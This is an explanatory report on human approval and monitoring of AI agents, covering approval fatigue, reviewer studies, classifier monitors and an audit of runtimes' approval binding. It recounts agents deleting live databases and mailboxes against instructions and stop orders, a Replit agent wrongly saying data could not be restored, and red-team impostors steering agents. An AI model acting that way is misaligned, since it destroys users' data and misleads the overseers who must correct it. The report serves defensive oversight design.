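According to Anthropic's usage records, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate doesn't measure how often they make the wrong decision. If 30 in 1,000 requests deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. A reviewer who refused 30 at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about one of the bad requests. Only someone who knew which requests were bad could tell the two reviewers apart.

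Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They probably read plans more closely than single commands, but a plan is also easier to disagree with. A developer might reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

Many users turn off approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole interpreter, which lets the agent run almost any script.

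Some of these users may be working in a sandbox where a mistake would do little harm, and others may trust the agent. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. If Dana has approved the same kind of change 20 times, that alone is not a good reason for the software to stop asking her.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some cases involved both. The reports don't show how often users approve bad requests, because people don't report the ones they refuse.

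### Clearer requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better description helps reviewers. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file came from.

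Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the request, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
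| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last version only combined relevant facts already in the log into a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This may well have helped, but after adjustment the effect could be anything from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the problem depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without this statement.

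ASU's card is closest to the second row, because it shows the exact action but not the history behind it. For the laptop, trusted software could add to the card that LT-0417 belongs to the finance director and has no open repair ticket. Dana would probably still catch fewer bad requests than these volunteers did. Half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious, whereas she may see hundreds of legitimate cards before a harmful one.

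People can also miss a discrepancy in plain view. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, asked 65 people to confirm logins on a phone after checking that a short code matched the one on the login screen. Participants approved more than 95% of the genuine requests, but also about half of the fraudulent ones. Results were similar for four- and six-character codes. Software can compare two codes without error, so the gateway should check that the laptop in the request is the one in the repair ticket, rather than rely on Dana to notice that LT-0417 has become LT-0471.

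A company also cannot rely on approvers to know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident.

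A well-timed warning can help people notice when an agent has been manipulated, but most still miss it. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports an experiment with 303 people in which attackers manipulated what an agent told its users. Only 8.6% of users noticed anything unusual after a general warning at the start, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output. A real system could raise such an alert only if it already suspected a problem.

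### Rarer requests

If fatigue is the main problem, people should review more carefully when they have fewer requests to answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a small test, in which 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

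One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight ordinary actions, leaving ten requests that included all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. Cutting the requests by almost half brought no improvement, although 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals were probably deliberate. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which exceeded the task but would alarm few people.

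A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Yan can't say why they approved so many, partly because each person's rules determined which requests that person saw. But 17 of the 35 approved at least one action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. If a company already knows it wants to forbid something, it should put the ban in the gateway's policy instead of asking Dana each time.

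Phone login requests are probably the closest everyday equivalent of Dana's cards, and they can work very well. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) examined Microsoft accounts whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. For accounts that also required approval through a phone notification, this protection failed only 0.97% of the time.

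This need not contradict Jubur and colleagues' result, because the situations differ. In the attack they considered, a fraudulent request arrives just after the user has started a genuine login, when the user is expecting a request. In many real attacks, the user isn't trying to log in, so any request is suspicious whatever it says, and ignoring it keeps the attacker out. Some attackers may also have given up before anyone answered, so the 0.97% figure doesn't measure how attentive users were. Dana would have a similar advantage if technicians always told her about a repair before asking the agent to start it, because any card she wasn't expecting would then be suspicious.

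Attackers can make people review requests less carefully by sending more of them. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* describes attackers with a stolen password who send hundreds of prompts in a short time, until the user accepts one by accident or to stop the prompts. Unnecessary requests from a legitimate service also make people less careful, but more slowly. According to *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), over 95% of participants expected services to send login notifications, but over 90% didn't want one at every login. People who get notifications about harmless logins learn to treat all login notifications as unimportant.

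### A second reviewer

Requiring two approvers seems an obvious way to catch more mistakes. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one catches a given command is

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

Three quarters of the commands would still get through. It would take about 15 such reviewers to match the classifier's 89%.

Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent. Dana and her manager would see the same card, so a detail that is hard for one to spot is probably hard for the other. Each may also approve quickly, relying on the other's review. If the two always missed the same commands, adding the second reviewer would leave the rate at 13.6%.

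Aviation research gives some support for this worry. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone when both used an automated aid. The crews were just as likely as the people working alone to miss a problem that the aid had failed to report and to follow its advice when other information contradicted it.

Hospitals have much more experience with double-checking, because many require two nurses to verify certain medicines. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still not enough evidence that this reduces errors. The second check is often not independent, each nurse may leave the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In observational studies, nurses carried out the required check anywhere from about half the time to almost always. *Oncology nurses‘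 beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a reduction of about 29%. The comparison's authors doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

A second signature still helps against a dishonest approver or a stolen phone, because the second person doesn't need to spot a subtle mistake to catch either one. The company could also get an independent second judgement by hiding the first decision until both people have answered. It could also ask them to check different things, with Dana confirming the reason for the repair with the technician and her manager confirming who owns the laptop.

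### How often to ask a person

Officials and companies disagree about how much to ask of people. At the October panel covered by MeriTalk, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. This position has merit because somebody has to answer for a consequential decision, and Yan's first group stopped more than half of the excessive actions. But asking every time causes the approval fatigue, or "consent fatigue", that NIST warns about. NIST compares agents that constantly ask for permission to attackers who flood a phone with login requests. It argues that once people approve without thinking, their approvals no longer provide the accountability they were meant to provide. NIST's post includes no measurements, but the low blocking rate late in Anthropic's sessions is consistent with the warning.

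Another approach is to save reviewers' attention for a few high-stakes actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares sending a reviewer five actions a day with sending 500, and uses a model of fatigue to show that asking for approval more often can make the outcome less safe. That result depends on the model's assumptions about fatigue. If Dana spends 33 seconds on each card, as reviewers did with the clearest version in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, five cards take less than three minutes and 500 take more than four and a half hours.

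*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every action is already under strain. Its alternatives include reviewing plans before the agent acts and flagging irreversible actions. People may welcome such checks if they are well timed. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that 81% of 48 participants preferred checks at well-chosen points during a task to a single check at the end, and that tasks took 13.5% less time. The study measured time and preference, but not how many dangerous actions people caught. Asking for approval rarely is therefore a sensible policy, but nobody has yet shown that approvers who see only a few serious requests review them well. Yan's small test found no benefit, and an approver who almost never sees a bad request may stop expecting one.

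Anthropic's answer is to have a classifier review routine actions first. Its experiment is the most direct comparison available between a classifier and human reviewers, and the classifier did much better at catching clearly dangerous commands mixed in with ordinary ones. Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

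A person who reviews the actions that the classifier allows may not catch many that it should have blocked. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier might also make people less watchful. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored simulated flight instruments, some of them with an automated aid that announced most events. The students with the aid knew it wasn't completely reliable, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those events.

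Dana could easily make the same mistake if her card showed that the classifier had found no problem. A company that uses both a classifier and signed approvals should probably leave that result off the card.

A company can measure how attentive its approvers are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The gateway could occasionally send Dana a card for a change she should refuse, with the action disabled so approving it has no effect. If 20 approvers each received one test card a month, the company would have 240 results after a year, enough to tell whether its staff catch most bad requests or closer to one in seven. The test cards would add slightly to everyone's workload, but they would give approvers a reason to expect that the next card might be wrong.

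## Audits, incidents and surveys of systems in use

A company needs a working approval check before it can send its approvers test cards. Some form of approval is common. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 15 of 21 agent systems in production relied on approvals while the agent was running. But an "approve" button looks much the same whether or not the software ties the approver's answer to a particular action.

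### An audit of ten agent runtimes

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues examined what developers get by default when they add an approval step to an agent. They chose ten runtimes that developers build on, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK and CrewAI. For nine, they wrote a test program and replaced the model with a simple stand-in, so that the results did not depend on a real model's behavior. The tenth, OpenClaw, is an assistant that people run on their own computers and needs a real model, so they read its released code instead. One library, smolagents, had no approval mechanism, while CrewAI and AutoGen had two each.

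A runtime failed on effect binding (P2) if any program entitled to resume the paused agent could also change the action. It was rated partial if only someone who could write to the stored records could change the action, and it passed if neither could. Editing a request before approving it is part of an approver's job, so this didn't count against a runtime.

| Property | Basis for the result | Result |
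|---|---|---|
| Agent independence (P1) | Design | Missing wherever the approval code runs in the agent's own process |
| Effect binding (P2) | Tests of eight mechanisms | Three passed, one was partial, four failed |
| Freshness and single use (P3) | Tests of seven mechanisms | Two passed, five were partial |
| Trusted rendering (P4) | Reading of code and documentation | Mostly left to the developer |
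| Non-repudiation (P5) | Reading of code and documentation | Missing from all |
| Flood resistance (P7) | Tests of seven mechanisms | Missing from all seven |

The OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval step for code and the library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) passed the binding test, and Google ADK partly passed. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and an approval hook in CrewAI failed, although the paper rates CrewAI's gap as minor. If a runtime fails this test, Dana could approve one change to LT-0417 and the runtime could carry out a different one without any sign of it on her phone.

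Five mechanisms had partial results for single use because their approvals have no nonce or expiry of their own, and only the run's saved state records that an approval has been used. The two that passed require a new approval for every call, which is safe but produces more requests. None of the seven limited how many requests an agent could raise in one run, and in five runtimes a single model turn left 20 approvals waiting.

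The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned yes or no, so none produced a record that a third party could verify. This result comes from reading the code and documentation, but a missing signature is fairly easy to establish that way.

Updating the software may not close a gap. An earlier report listed Agno releases up to 3.0.9 as lacking effect binding. Kodathala and colleagues found the same gap in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the newest release they tested, though 3.1.3 had improved single use. A company that checks only whether its version is on a published list of affected releases could miss the gap in its own system.

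The audit shows how the runtimes behave by default. A careful developer can close several of these gaps by giving each approval a nonce, building the approval card from structured data and letting only a trusted service resume the agent, but nobody knows how many developers do. The criteria come from ASU's designers, and ASU unsurprisingly meets most of them. The audit was also done without contacting the runtimes' maintainers. The most important omission for a company is probably that the test procedures written for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor were never run, because many companies will buy a finished product like these instead of building an agent from a library.

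### AP2, Microsoft's toolkit and MCP

The same paper tested three approval designs by running their public code with placeholder data. Google's payment protocol, AP2, maintained effect binding in every test. It partly lacked trusted rendering, because two different payees could look the same on its sample approval card. It also enforces a total budget only if the developer's software tracks earlier payments. Both gaps are in sample code or in work left to developers, not in the signed mandate itself.

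Microsoft's toolkit was the strongest design from another organisation. Its binding and single-use protections both held, but it lacked flood resistance and accepted 50 waiting requests. A smaller problem was that three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in checking software written in another language. Such a mismatch fails safely, because the system rejects a genuine approval, but it could be a nuisance for an outside auditor.

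The forms that MCP uses to ask the user questions partway through a task lacked trusted rendering, since the user's software receives whatever text the tool's server wrote, and nothing tied the user's answer to a particular action. In one test, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 produced identical requests. MCP still passed the audit's binding test, because the details of the action stay on the server, where the program that resumes the agent can't alter them. A pass therefore shows that the action stayed the same between the request and the execution. It doesn't show that anybody told the user what the action was. (The MCP specification already directs sensitive requests to a separate web page.)

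Most successful attacks on real designs exploited what the approver saw, so companies comparing products should examine the approval card at least as closely as the cryptography.

### The PocketOS database deletion

First-hand accounts of incidents can show how a failure happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often failures happen, because people rarely write about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

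PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

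Nobody had given the agent permission to delete live data. It found a credential in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the Railway account.

According to Crane, the agent's rules prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. The rule as quoted concerns commands for git, a tool that tracks changes to code, so strictly it didn't cover a request to a hosting company. The quotation comes from an explanation the agent wrote after the deletion. Crane calls this a confession, but a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real one.

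**Controls outside the model.** Railway checked that the credential was valid, and it was. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the rule Railway's programming interface followed as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs," where a mutation is a request that changes something. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a more limited credential. Crane says Railway's credentials could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway offered credentials limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

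Railway would have stopped the deletion if it had required signed approval for every request to delete a volume, because the credential alone would not have been enough. A check inside Cursor would not have been reliable, since the credential also worked without Cursor. A gateway run by PocketOS could have failed for the same reason, as long as the agent could read a file containing a powerful credential. Crane draws much the same conclusion, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and asking for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself.

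Trusted software would also have had to look up the volume and show the approver, on the card, that a live service was using it. The agent had apparently mistaken it for a test volume, and a person shown only its identifier might have done the same.

Railway eventually recovered the data, as both companies confirmed (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and the company has now extended the delay to its programming interface. For deleted data, a delay may be a better first defence than an approval, because it works even if nobody was paying attention. A delay would help much less with LT-0417, because if a thief takes the laptop while its encryption is off, the company can't undo the change afterwards.

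### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent had direct access to the live database, and SaaStr admits it had never realised that the development version of the app used that database too. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Nothing outside the model enforced these instructions, and SaaStr writes that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze.

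A signed-approval check between the agent and the live database would have held the deletion until Lemkin answered, and during a freeze he would presumably have refused. A fixed rule denying every change until a given date would also have blocked the deletion without asking him anything, so a freeze doesn't really call for approvals. While the agent was developing the app, it needed to change the database constantly, and an approval request for every change would have worn him out within a day.

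Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, according to Fortune. This separation would make signatures much more practical, because only the rare changes to live data would need one. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it amounts to an enforced freeze.

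The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. An agent's own report is weak evidence of what it did or whether anyone can undo it, so investigators need a log from the gateway or the database.

### An assistant that stopped waiting for permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting messages anyway. In posts that Willison reproduces, Yue describes telling the agent to stop from her phone, seeing it carry on, and running to the computer to stop it there.

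The agent could delete anything in the mailbox, and Yue mentions no check between its commands and her email. She said that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction from the agent's history. This fits the experiments on compaction, but it may not be the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one.

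Her original instruction and her orders to stop both reached the agent as text, which its model might or might not follow. If a gateway had held the mailbox password and required her signature for deletions, the first batch would have waited for her approval, whether or not the agent's history still contained her instruction. She could also have stopped the agent from her phone by blocking it at the gateway.

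None of these three incidents involved an attacker or a forged approval. A plain "approve" button on a system the agent couldn't reach would have stopped all three as well as a passkey would. They are strong evidence for putting the check outside the model, but almost no evidence about whether the approval needs a signature. Evidence on that would have to come from cases in which somebody pretends to be the approver.

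### Agents that judged identity from names and tone

*Agents of Chaos* describes a laboratory study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make a group of live agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a chat account and permission to run commands on its own virtual machine. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted.

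The agents had no reliable way to tell who was writing to them. The agent that accepted an impostor in a new channel had relied mainly on the display name and tone. Impersonation was often unnecessary, because agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners if nothing looked obviously harmful. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

Asking for confirmation didn't always help. One agent asked twice before making a drastic change to its owner's email set-up, and both times the person who wanted the change answered. The agent followed a sensible rule, but nothing ensured that its question went to somebody with the authority to answer.

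In another case, two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they checked by asking the owner's chat account, which would have given the same reassurance if an impostor had controlled it. They also refused every other form of proof, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained control. The remedy is a recovery procedure that the company runs outside the chat, similar to the one for when Dana loses her phone.

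Each of these cases lacked agent independence, since the answer came through a channel that an impostor could use. A signed approval would have replaced the judgement about a name with a check against an enrolled key. The study suggests giving agents the fixed identifier behind a chat account, but notes that this works only within one platform.

*Agents of Chaos* was not designed to measure how often agents fail. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. The agents also ran on only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may be harder to fool.

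### What security staff report

Netskope's *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* is based on a survey of 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals by the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders in early 2026. Netskope, which sells security products for AI, supported the survey. One question was whether the respondent's organisation could "prevent a risky AI-driven action", such as an agent deleting a code repository, before it happened.

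| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, with controls that act before the action runs | 9% |
| Partially, for some actions | 24% |
| No, staff would see it only in the logs afterwards | 35% |
| No, staff can't see what agents do | 32% |

The report's summary claims from this that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. That overstates the result, because the 91% includes the 24% who can prevent some actions. The survey also put the question to all respondents, including the 10% whose organisations prohibit autonomous agents and the 34% who only experiment with them. Some of these respondents may have no agents that need controls. Even so, two thirds of the sample said they could not stop a risky action in advance. That is a poor result for companies that already let AI change things, and only 29% limited their AI tools to reading.

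Respondents most often reported that AI had write access to collaboration tools (53%) and email (40%). The survey's list of systems did not include laptops or the consoles that manage them, so we can't tell from it how many companies have an agent like the one that handles LT-0417. But 8% gave AI write access to their identity provider, the system that records who employees are. At those companies, an agent might be able to enrol its own key as an approver's.

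When Netskope asked how organisations mainly enforce their AI security policies, 31% chose written rules that depend on employees' compliance and 23% chose real-time blocking. Another 11% had no such policies or did not enforce them. 37% of the organisations reported that AI had caused an operational problem in the previous year, though only 8% called the disruption significant. All these figures are self-reported, and the stated margin of error of 2.77 percentage points covers sampling error but not mistakes by respondents who can't see what their agents do.

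A smaller survey found that agents often go beyond their permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, questioned 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, an AI security company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Its chief executive says that such violations are routine at nine in ten organisations. That figure depends heavily on what respondents counted as a violation, which could range from reading one file too many to deleting a live database.

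Neither survey measures signed approvals. Netskope recommends human approval for high-risk actions, such as creating accounts and changing permissions, but does not report how many companies require it or how many could prove who gave it. A future survey could ask whether an agent at the respondent's company can make a damaging change without a named person's approval, and whether anyone has tested this.
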